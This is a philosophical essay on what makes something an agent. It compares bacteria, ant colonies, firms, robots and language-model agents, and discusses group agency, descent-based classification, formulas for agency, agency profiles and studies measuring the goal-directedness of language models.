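Unlike ants, people can discuss what their group should think and do. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as something that represents its surroundings, has motivations about how they should be, and can act on both. Their simplest example is a small robot that sets toppled cylinders upright. They argue that a group can meet this definition if its members organise themselves so that the group forms consistent judgements and acts on them.

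Adopting the majority's view on each question does not always work for a group, as List and Pettit show with an example from legal theory. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant did what it prohibited.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant do what it prohibited? | Is the defendant liable? |
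|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The majority accepts both conditions for liability and yet finds the defendant not liable.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that this is a general problem. When two or more people judge linked propositions like these, no procedure meets all four of the following conditions:

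- It works for every combination of consistent individual views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- The group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- The group's judgements are complete and consistent.

To be consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of the other conditions. If it lets one member decide everything, it gives up equal weight, and its judgements are that member's. Courts can instead give up the third condition by voting on the two reasons and deriving the verdict from them. This court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree.

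A board can also make inconsistent decisions over several meetings. Suppose that a firm can't afford both a pay rise and its research budget without borrowing. A majority of its three directors votes against borrowing in January, for the pay rise in March and for the research budget in June. Each director's own votes may be consistent, because each may have supported only two of these decisions, yet the firm can't carry out all three. It can act on a coherent plan only if the board notices the conflict and reverses one of the decisions.

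List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitude to each question is not just a summary of its members' attitudes to that question. They accept that members' attitudes and the way the group is organised together determine what it thinks. Anyone who knew the judges' votes and the court's procedure, for example, could predict the verdict without treating the court as an agent. List and Pettit reply that many different combinations of individual views can produce the same group judgement, and that tracking the group is often the only practical way to predict what it will do. This is a good reason to describe some groups as agents, but it doesn't show that they have minds in any further sense.

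### Firms, states and colonies

According to *Human societal development*, Herbert Spencer based much of his sociology on the old comparison between societies and organisms, and since the mid-1990s some scientists have suggested that human society is going through a transition in individuality. If so, firms and states might be agents in much the same way as colonies.

Selection can shape a colony as a unit because colonies produce new colonies that probably inherit their way of foraging, but firms seldom reproduce this way. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that competition selects among firms' routines, such as their methods of setting prices. But a routine can spread when one firm copies it from another, without any firm reproducing. Copying can make firms more efficient without making their employees' reproduction depend on the firm's success.

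People also keep their own reproductive and personal interests. Employees raise children whether or not their firm does well, and they can resign and join a competitor. A liver cell can't normally move to another body, and an ant that enters a neighbouring nest is likely to be attacked. Audits and dismissals resemble policing, but firms have no equivalent of the single-cell bottleneck or of separate reproductive cells. As a result, a firm's apparent goals may be those of whoever controls it. A firm that gives up this year's profit to pay for research may meet Watson's criterion, but if it did so only because the founder insisted, the foresight belonged to one member.

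These differences count against calling a firm an organism, but an agent may not need to be an organism. Mann (2024) argues in *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart* that even within biology, being an agent and being an organism are separate ways of being an individual. If so, it would be odd to deny that a firm is an agent merely because it did not evolve as a unit. Some firms and courts also check new decisions against earlier ones and correct contradictions, which no known ant colony does.

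Ant colonies, firms and states can all act toward goals, but for different reasons. An ant colony regulates its foraging because selection favoured ancestral colonies whose workers responded usefully to contact with one another, and no ant needs to know the colony's goal. A firm or state depends on people who understand at least some of its goals and keep applying its rules, and those people can decide to change the goals or dissolve the group.

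## Classifying agents by descent, structure or capacity

Ant colonies and firms both act toward goals as groups, but whether they belong in the same class depends on what the classification is for. Sorting agents by descent would put the colony near the wasps and leave out the firm, which isn't a lineage of organisms. Sorting them by structure would mean comparing how they are put together and what keeps them going; for example, an ant colony raises its own workers, while a firm hires people whom others raised. Sorting them by capacity might put the firm with chimpanzees, because both can plan.

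### Descent

Classifying by descent works because related organisms inherit many traits together from a common ancestor. A zoologist who learns that a newly discovered animal is a mammal can predict that it has three small bones in each middle ear and that the females produce milk.

Researchers can draw family trees of AI models, but a language model shares no ancestor with any animal. Chai and Railton point out that natural selection favoured cooperative emotions and abilities in humans over a very long time, whereas AI agents start their training from scratch. If a person writes kindly, we can guess a good deal about how they will behave, but we have much less reason to make the same guess about a model.

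The training text complicates this because people wrote it. A model's sentences resemble ours because it learned from us, much as a parrot learns to say "hello". The likeness is therefore neither homology, which comes from a common ancestor, nor analogy, which arises separately. It supports inferences about what the model picked up, but little else. A model that has processed millions of complaints can write like an angry customer, but this doesn't show that anything in it works the way a person's anger does.

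Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues that a definition of agency should be neutral about origins, because otherwise it would exclude AI systems and groups before anyone had examined them. With a neutral definition, researchers could still discover that only evolved beings are agents.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson published a thought experiment that separates what a thing is like now from how it came about. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson thought Swampman couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and he didn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

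The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories which hold that what a thought is about depends at least partly on functions, and that functions usually depend on history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive. Swampman has no history of evolution or learning, so on these theories its thoughts aren't about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that this was the main reason the author's colleagues gave, in an informal survey, for not accepting such a theory.

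Defenders reply that their theory concerns what thoughts are in actual creatures, just as chemists who identified water with H₂O didn't have to worry about an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same. In *On Swampkinds*, Ruth Millikan defends the role of history. Members of a species resemble one another because of their common history, which is why biologists can examine some hearts and learn about the rest. Swampman resembles people only by accident, so we have no such reason to apply what we know about people to it.

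Millikan is right about how we normally learn what something will do. But Swampman is by stipulation an exact duplicate, so we already know that its heart will pump, that it will step out of the way of a car, and that it will try the back door if the front door is locked. Its behaviour therefore meets the feedback account of goal-directedness, and because its cells rebuild their own parts, it also meets the account based on organisational closure. Whatever its words mean, refusing to call it an agent would mean that only one of two beings that behave identically for the next hour is an agent. Descent helps to explain agents and to predict traits that we can't observe directly, but it doesn't seem necessary for agency.

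A language model is not much like Swampman, because it has a long history of training that repeatedly changed its parameters according to what they produced. Even a theory that requires a history might accept this kind.

### Convergent evolution

Some knowledge about animals could apply to AI even though the two share no common ancestor. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) starts with sharks and dolphins, whose distant ancestors looked very different. Both lineages came to chase fish, and both evolved streamlined bodies, which move through water with less effort. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

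Kulveit and Hadshar describe convergent evolution in terms of basins and attractors. A lineage enters a basin when it meets certain conditions, and selection then pulls it toward an attractor. For vertebrates that hunt fish in a certain way, the attractor is a streamlined shape. If similar pressures act on anything that has to process information, AI systems may end up with some of the same solutions as animals.

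A widespread trait is evidence of convergence only if it evolved independently several times. Kulveit and Hadshar give hooves as an example of one that did not, because hoofed animals inherited them from a common ancestor. Eyes are much better evidence, since visual organs may have evolved hundreds of times. High intelligence evolved separately in primates, crows, elephants, and whales and dolphins. These animals are all social, which fits the hypothesis that intelligence is most useful when the hardest thing to predict is another intelligent animal.

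Convergence has limits even among animals. Invertebrates that hunt in the same water as sharks didn't develop the shark's shape, so the selection pressure toward that shape acts only on certain kinds of bodies. It also leaves many traits unchanged. Dolphins have an outline much like a shark's but still have to come up for air. For AI, nobody knows which basins a given system is in.

Agency may be only a weak attractor. Kulveit and Hadshar observe that many animals act as if they had goals, but that predicting their behavior usually also requires knowing their habits and instincts. They guess that, for most animals, pursuing goals more consistently isn't worth the extra information processing.

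Language models are poor evidence of convergence, because one that plans a journey the way people do may have learned this from people's descriptions of their journeys. AlphaZero, a program for board games, is better evidence. As Chai and Railton recount, it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. It rediscovered many openings that human players had worked out over centuries, and it also found new moves. The rules of chess evidently favour certain openings regardless of who plays, but few tasks outside games have such fixed rules.

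### Maps of possible minds

In the 1960s the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells by a few measurements, such as how fast the coil widens, and plotted which combinations exist in nature. Large parts of his plot were empty. In *Cognition spaces* (2026), Solé, Seoane and colleagues apply the same method to anything that senses, processes information and acts on it. They hope the pattern of occupied and empty regions will be more informative than another definition of cognition.

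The paper has three maps. The map of systems without brains has axes for spatial, computational and developmental complexity. It includes bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, which are small moving clusters that researchers build from frog cells. The map of animals, robots and software has axes for agency, computational complexity and interaction between agents. The third map covers pairs of a person and an AI system. The main text gives its axes as the complexity of the AI, the depth of the exchange and how much control the person keeps, but the caption replaces control with the complexity of the person's thinking, so this map is evidently provisional.

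Solé and colleagues don't assume that an empty region is impossible to fill, since evolution may never have reached it or engineers may not yet know how to build anything there. They expect hybrids of living and artificial parts to fill some of the gaps. A slime mould on an open surface spreads irregularly, but in a maze it settles into short routes between pieces of food. The walls limit where the mould can grow but contain no information about the best route. In another experiment, researchers put small robots among insects, which accepted them into the group. The robots could change the group's decisions even when in the minority.

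On the map that includes animals and software, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and animals. Solé and colleagues attribute the gap to what each can lose. An organism continues to exist only if it does certain things. People can copy, pause or restart a program, and its failures seldom harm it permanently.

This difference is real, but the gap on the maps follows largely from the definition. Solé and colleagues define agency as regulating one's interactions with the environment to sustain oneself, and engineers design most software so that it doesn't have to sustain itself. The maps also have no units, and the researchers placed each system by judgement, so the width of the gap means little.

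### A formula for agency

Solé and colleagues also propose a formula that could, in principle, replace these judgements. Let *x* be the state of a system and *E* the state of its environment. The viability function *V*(*x*, *E*) measures how far the system is from breaking down or dying. The policy *π* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Over a period of length *T*, the system can expect a total viability of

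*J*(*π*) = expected value of ∫₀ᵀ *V*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*t*)) d*t*,

and its agency is

*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|.

Agency is therefore high if a change in how the system acts would make a large difference to its expected viability.

A policy contains many probabilities, but an example with invented numbers can vary just one. Let *p* be the probability that a bacterium prolongs a run when food is getting richer, and let *V* go from 0 (dead) to 1 (in perfect condition). Suppose that over ten hours the cell's average viability is 0.3 if it never prolongs such a run and 0.7 if it always does, with an even rise in between. Then

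*J* = 10 × (0.3 + 0.4*p*) = 3 + 4*p*,

so *A* is 4. For a chat model, let *p* be the probability that it answers a question carefully, and let *V* measure how safe its files and servers are. Engineers keep the servers running whatever the model writes, so *V* stays at, say, 0.99. *J* is then 9.9 for every *p*, and *A* is 0.

The formula has a flaw that does not show up in this example. Suppose a cell's best tumbling rate is intermediate, and evolution has tuned the cell to exactly that rate. The slope at the top of a smooth curve is zero, so the formula gives this cell no agency with respect to tumbling. A better measure would compare the system's actual policy with one that ignores its surroundings. For a bacterium that always prolongs its runs when food is getting richer, this comparison gives 7 − 3 = 4, the same as before.

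A hospital patient who is awake but can move only her eyes poses a more serious problem. A machine breathes for her, nurses feed her, and she is dictating a book by blinking. Suppose her viability over the next week averages 0.5 whatever she dictates. Changing her policy then makes no difference to *J*, so her agency is zero, the same as the chat model's.

Suppose that a company will retire a chat model after a year if users rate it poorly. Let *V* be 1 while the model is in service and 0 afterwards, and let *T* be two years. If careful answers give it a 90% chance of a second year and careless ones a 20% chance, *J* is 1.9 for careful answers and 1.2 for careless ones. The difference is 0.7 years, or 35% of the period, close to the bacterium's 40%. The model does not have to represent ratings or retirement for this result to hold.

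Solé and colleagues could reply that retirement isn't death, because the company can keep the files and restart the model. Then *V* hardly falls and the score returns to about zero. But if the company deletes the files, the score goes up again, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. They could also count the patient's heartbeat and immune responses among her actions. That would raise her score, but it would raise an unconscious patient's score just as much.

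The formula therefore measures how much a system's survival depends on what it does. That is useful to know, but it isn't what we usually mean by agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body can't carry out its intentions. Dung says that people who can communicate only with their eyes lack efficacy, the ability to affect the world without help, but still rate highly in every other respect.

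### Profiles of capacities

Dung's verdict on such patients relies on an agency profile, which describes an agent by its degree on several separate capacities, without a single rank. Chai and Railton suggest seven:

- Representation: detecting and representing the environment, its own state and the actions open to it.
- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using its resources to pursue them.
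- Expectation: estimating how valuable the results of each action would be.
- Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on that basis or another.
- Planning and self-monitoring: forming sequences of actions and carrying them out over time.
- Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
- Autonomy: doing all this without outside control.

These capacities support one another. A system can't learn from a surprise unless it expected something else. Chai and Railton count even a sponge larva as an agent with a low profile. It has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts work when it detects dust. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path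 as the larva, but it doesn't use information to get there.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile four systems on four dimensions chosen to help regulators. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without direction. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people, or directly in the physical world. Goal complexity depends on how well the system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

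| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. The car therefore outranks AlphaGo, and Claude outranks both AlphaGo and ChatGPT. The car and Claude can't be ranked against each other, because the car acts more independently but can do fewer kinds of task.

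Some of the scores are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy of 1 because it can't change the rules of Go, although they say it has completely mastered its small world. Under their own scheme, a system with full control of a simulated environment scores 3. They also stress that profiles change. Connecting a model to a web browser can quickly raise its efficacy without changing its parameters or training history. Profiles are therefore more useful to a regulator than descent, but someone has to keep them up to date.

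Other researchers choose different dimensions. Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and the ability to act for reasons. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses three: how rigid a system's preferences are, how well it works without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Researchers can also use the same word for different properties. López-Díaz and Gershenson define autonomy as regenerating one's own constraints, which any bacterium does. Dung holds that a high degree of autonomy requires relying more on learning than on innate knowledge, which would put a cat well above a bacterium.

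The right way to classify agents depends on the purpose. Crook uses eight dimensions in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* to explain why people can fail to notice an artificial agent. We tend to recognise agents by their bodies and by how they start moving on their own. A program that recommends videos has neither feature, so people may not be on their guard against it, even though it is good at learning and at pursuing its goal of longer viewing. For legal purposes, Fourie (2026) separates legal from moral agency in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, so that the law could treat an AI system as an agent without supposing that it is a moral one.

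### Six agents under three principles

The table applies each principle to six systems.

| System | Descent | Structure | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Shares a distant ancestor with all other known cells | Builds and repairs itself; no nervous system | Follows gradients with a few seconds of memory; cannot plan |
| Ant colony | Comes from an earlier colony; its ants descend from solitary wasps | Raises its own workers; no central control | Adjusts foraging to food and often humidity; in some species, compares possible nest sites and chooses one |
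| Chimpanzee | Great ape, closely related to humans | Maintains its own body; has a central brain | Learns, compares options and plans |
| Firm | No biological lineage of its own; copies routines from other firms | People join, leave and keep its rules going | Can plan for years, using its members' abilities |
| Robot vacuum | No biological ancestor; engineers designed it | People build and repair it | Maps rooms and avoids obstacles; has one narrow task |
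| Language-model agent | No ancestor in common with animals; learned from human text | People maintain its computers; a scaffold supplies memory and tools | Plans and works on many kinds of task; most goals come from users |

The principles can give very different results for the bacterium and the vacuum. The bacterium keeps itself alive, while the vacuum can't replace its own filter. Of the two, however, only the vacuum can map a room. Structure is the best guide to which agents would still be active in a city a year after all the people left. The bacteria and ants would be, but the vacuum and the language-model agent would have stopped. Capacity is the better guide to which of the six could find a way around a locked door.

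Descent matters most for traits we can't test directly, such as the capacity to feel pain. A chimpanzee that screams after a fall is probably in pain, because it inherited much the same nerves and brain as we did. A language-model agent that writes "that hurt" doesn't give us the same reason to think it is in pain, since it could have learned the phrase from people who were.

### Is agency relative to the observer's choices?

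Each row of the table assumes that we know where the system ends and what it is trying to do. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the system alone doesn't determine either, and that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that someone has to make first. They divide the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four and argue that each requires an arbitrary choice.

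An observer has to draw a boundary to identify an individual. When someone uses a stick, for example, the observer could count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The observer also has to choose which variables to include in a causal model to identify the source of an action, and the same system can appear as an agent in one model but not in another.

Goals are harder still, because every behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything the system does, since no other action would have earned more.

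Whether a system adapts also depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting the two never does, so the thermostat adapts only if a change in output is enough.

If Abel and colleagues are right, the structural and capacity profiles are incomplete until someone states the frame. Classification by descent depends less on the frame, because it is a historical fact which colony produced which. But this fact doesn't tell us whether to count the colony or the ant as the agent.

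The weak point in the argument is the word "arbitrary". A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but nobody can choose it at will, and we can compare any two passengers within one frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats agency similarly, measuring it relative to a level of description, a time horizon and other choices, and comparing systems only when these choices match.

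Dung too says that a system has a goal when attributing the goal helps to predict what it does, but he replies that the patterns which make the prediction work are objective. If we block a squirrel's route to a nut, it finds another, whereas a rock that meets a wall just stops. A reward of zero fits every behaviour only because it predicts none. Abel and colleagues accept that a preference for simple or useful explanations can rule out such empty goals, but they count it as one more choice of frame. Astronomers use the same preference to choose between theories of planetary orbits, so relying on it is no special reason to call agency arbitrary.

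Some boundaries are also better than others. A line around a bacterium's membrane encloses a system that maintains itself, unlike a line through the middle of the cell. Abel and colleagues claim only that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and they leave a formal proof of frame-dependence to later work.

Their argument is much stronger for language-model agents, which have no membrane. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the agent forgets each exchange and never starts anything. If we include the scaffold, it remembers its earlier steps and can work for hours. If we also include the user, it sets its own goals. The profile also depends on the period and the measure of viability. The chat model in the invented examples scored 0 over ten hours and 0.7 over two years. Two evaluators could therefore give the same product very different profiles while agreeing about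 everything it does.

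## Whether artificial systems can be agents in the biological sense

A language-model agent can plan and carry out a day's programming, which is far beyond any bacterium. Yet some biologists and philosophers hold that the bacterium is an agent and the program is not, because only the bacterium has to keep itself in existence. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agent acts on norms of its own.
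2. A system's norms are its own only if its existence depends on meeting them.
3. An AI system's existence does not depend on what it does.

If all three are true, no AI system is an agent.

Norms here are standards of success and failure, like a bacterium's need to avoid poison. A chatbot's wrong answer is bad for the user and perhaps for the company that runs it, but it is harder to see how it could be bad for the chatbot. The argument developed from work on organisational closure and the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009.

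### Cells and programs

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) defends the argument by comparing programs with living cells. A cell manufactures its own parts, and its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so. A program always works on behalf of a person or an organisation. Jaeger applies this even to language models, whose developers set them only the very general task of continuing text. A cell also has to spend energy to stay in existence, whereas people can store a program, erase it and reload it without impairing it.

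Jaeger relates these differences to the design of computers. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes specify chains of amino acids, but a chain becomes a working enzyme only when it folds into the right shape, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. Some of these enzymes read and copy the genes, so if genes are software, they help build the hardware that runs them.

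Programmers can imitate some of this. Since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata, they have known how to write simulations in which patterns build copies of themselves. Jaeger accepts this but doubts that a simulation could capture everything a cell can do. He also points out that current AI methods don't work this way.

Language-model agents contradict another of Jaeger's claims, that algorithms can't use common sense or deal with ambiguity because they exist in a "small world" where every problem is defined in advance. These agents now routinely take a vague request, such as finding out why a website is slow, and work out what the problem is. They do this without manufacturing any part of themselves, so handling ambiguity doesn't seem to require being alive. This doesn't refute the claim about goals, but that claim can no longer be supported by listing things machines can't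 do.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the 2009 conditions to language models. They find that a model isn't an individual, because people build and maintain it. It isn't even clear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the trained network, or the computer, which works the same way whatever program it runs. A model also lacks norms of its own, because developers choose the error that training reduces, and nothing happens to the model if it does badly. As evidence, they mention that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when someone asks, but not otherwise. This evidence is weaker now, because newer models often correct themselves partway through their reasoning.

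They think a language model can partly meet the condition of being the source of its own activity. On its own, a model responds to a prompt and stops. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself by notes and photographs. When a scaffold feeds the model's output back to it, the model changes the conditions it responds to next.

They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out long sequences of operations without help but doesn't define its own identity or norms. This one converses with people and connects them to an enormous body of digitised writing, so talking to it is like talking to a library. Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because people wrote the training text for their own purposes, and further training keeps it within limits that people accept. But in their view, the output doesn't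 serve any purpose of the model's own.

They don't conclude that language models are trivial. They think a person and a model together can produce what they call "midtended" agency, which is closer to forming an intention than to using a tool. For instance, someone who starts an email without knowing what to say may adopt the aim of the model's draft as their own.

Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that language models easily count as agents on the view that minds are systems that process representations. They deny only that the models are autonomous agents. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, draw the same distinction by calling language-model agents "agentic" and self-producing systems "agential".

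### Goals that do not serve survival

A hunger striker may die from acting on a norm, which seems to contradict the premise that a system's norms are its own only if its existence depends on meeting them. Jaeger replies in a footnote that most self-sacrifice benefits offspring or other relatives, so inclusive fitness explains it, and that suicide requires a person to overcome a powerful instinct to survive. Neither point answers the objection. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder because this helps her relatives has still met a norm by doing something that killed her, and an act that goes against a person's survival instinct is still their own.

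A better reply, from Barandiaran and Almendros, is that norms can also come from a network of habits that sustain one another. For example, a philosopher reads, argues and writes, and doing these things keeps her a philosopher. Her norm of writing well is her own because this identity would fade if she stopped trying to meet it. The hunger striker fits this account because eating would save her life, but she might no longer be the person she takes herself to be.

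The reply defends the premise by weakening it, and the weaker premise doesn't obviously exclude machines. Suppose a language-model agent keeps a file of its working habits, reads it each morning and rewrites it each evening according to what it did that day, and a rule deletes any habit the agent hasn't used for a month. Its habits would then last only as long as it acted on them. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that a programmer wrote the deletion rule, and that a text file is a poor substitute for a brain that changes with everything it does. But people don't choose how their brains forget either, and the file's shortcomings compared with a brain are a matter of degree.

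### Goals that came from elsewhere

Jaeger objects that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, but in a sense a squirrel's do too. Natural selection gave squirrels their taste for nuts, and people get many of their goals from parents and schools. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes a similar point about responsibility. A judge who holds someone liable for breach of contract doesn't ask whether that person controlled everything that formed their character, and if such control were required, nobody would be responsible for anything.

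Defenders of the argument can reply that natural selection has no purposes, whereas a company trains a model to serve its customers. Sheepdogs are a problem for this reply because breeders selected them for human purposes and their work benefits farmers, yet few people would deny that a sheepdog is acting when it heads off a straying ewe. Defenders can still say that the dog eats, heals and keeps itself alive, but that bases its agency on self-maintenance rather than on the origin of its goals.

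### Machines that depend on their own actions

A robot vacuum that fails to reach its charger stops working, so its continued operation depends partly on its own actions. The dependence is shallow, because the owner can carry it to the charger and it will work as before, whereas a mouse that starves to death cannot be revived. Jaeger adds that people provide a robot's sensors and motors and the rules that connect them to its program, while an organism grows its own. To remove this difference, a program would have to make its own hardware, which would require much more adaptable materials than engineers now have. This is a forecast about engineering, though, and a robot that mined metal, made its own spare parts and rusted away if it stopped doing so would seem to meet all three of the 2009 conditions.

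Software raises a more awkward case for the argument from self-maintenance. Two copies of one language-model agent might each work as a freelance translator on a rented server. Someone has prepaid the first copy's rent for ten years. The second has to pay rent from its earnings, and the hosting company will permanently delete it if it falls behind. For a month, both find customers, check their translations and fix mistakes in exactly the same way. According to the argument, only the second copy even begins to qualify as an agent. We might reasonably say that only the second copy has something to lose, but it is much odder to say that the first isn't doing anything because someone else paid its rent.

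The argument identifies an important property that present AI systems lack, at least in the form that cells have it. But this property seems more relevant to whether a system has needs than to whether it acts. A bacterium needs sugar, while a language-model agent can be trying to repair software even though it doesn't need the software to work.

### Evidence from behaviour and from the inside

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares two ways of deciding whether something is an agent. The first is to look, as a physiologist would, for an internal organisation that makes action possible. The argument from self-maintenance takes this approach, which risks excluding anything built differently from familiar agents. The second is to rely on behaviour alone, as a field biologist does on meeting an unknown species. This risks seeing agents everywhere, since people readily attribute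 agency even to simple shapes moving on a screen. In one experiment that Wong cites, people judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and real humans to be human in 67%, but this did little to settle whether GPT-4 was an agent. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence.

List, who defended the agency of groups with Pettit, argues that AI systems can be agents too. As with groups, he requires only that a system act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, so it need not be alive. To test for such states, he uses Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats its success at explaining behaviour as evidence that the states are real, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

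List thinks a language model's being trained only to predict words doesn't rule out agency. Keeping track of facts helps with predicting text, so training could produce states that work like beliefs. He also thinks an engineer's description of the same system as electricity flowing through microchips doesn't rule out agency. A neuroscientist can describe a voter as firing neurons, but this doesn't explain why the voter chose one party over another. Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, and List compares these to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

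List does not want to count thermostats and chess computers as agents, because simpler explanations work equally well for them. This is right for thermostats. For a chess computer, the simpler explanation is a rule that assigns a next move to every position. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write the rule out, and in practice people predict a chess program by assuming that it is trying to win. List grants agency to systems too complex for any other kind of explanation to be feasible. A strong chess program seems to be one of them, so he may have to accept it as a very narrow kind of agent.

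According to Wong, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning makes a system sensitive to how useful its outputs are for getting reward, and so gives it goals of its own in some sense. This would not apply to a model that has only been pretrained, because in pretraining each guess is corrected directly and its consequences play no part.

A model is sensitive to reward while it is learning, but developers usually end that process before they release it. The released model might then repeat whatever earned reward in training, just as a rat in the lever experiments may, with enough practice, keep pressing for food it no longer wants. A better sign of a goal is that the model changes course when it learns, partway through a task, that nobody wants the result any more. Language-model agents often do this, but then the goal comes from the user's instructions at least as much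 as from past rewards.

None of the dimensions in Dung's agency profile requires life, so a language-model agent can have agency to some degree. Autonomy is the hardest dimension to apply, because Dung ties it to learning. If a model's training counts as learning, the model has learned almost everything it can do. If training is more like evolution, almost all of a newly released model's abilities are built in, and its autonomy is low.

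### Does a model try its best?

A model may miss a goal because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations with toy blocks in a text-based world. They defined goal-directedness (GD) as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

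In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single measurement and 0.2 cm for the average of 16. The researchers separately asked each model to estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. Suppose, with invented figures, that random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the simulation gives 17.4 cm, and the model actually builds one of 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

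Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Most models fell short of a full score, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect something stable about each model.

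The score reflects effort, which is only part of agency. A thermostat uses its full capacity to hold a temperature, so it would get a full score. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal that developers may have trained into it, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals trading off a goal against saving energy. They also had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's responses. Such models have since become the basis of the most capable agents.

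### Looking for the goal inside a model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both a model's internals and its behaviour. They described 300 mazes in text to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time, with ten attempts at each maze. On the smallest grids, 7 by 7 squares, about 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was heading for the goal rather than simply favouring certain directions.

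Some other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, in which case this association was competing with the goal in the prompt.

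Arghal and colleagues then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to identify what was in each square of the maze from the numbers inside the model. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Its guesses for the positions of the goal and the model were, on average, less than two steps off. After the model had reasoned, a different probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

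On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this decoded map, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with an imprecise representation of where things were. But some mistakes would fit a slightly wrong map by luck, because two of the four possible moves in an open maze are often equally good. The model's moves as a whole also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one (about 87% versus 82.5%).

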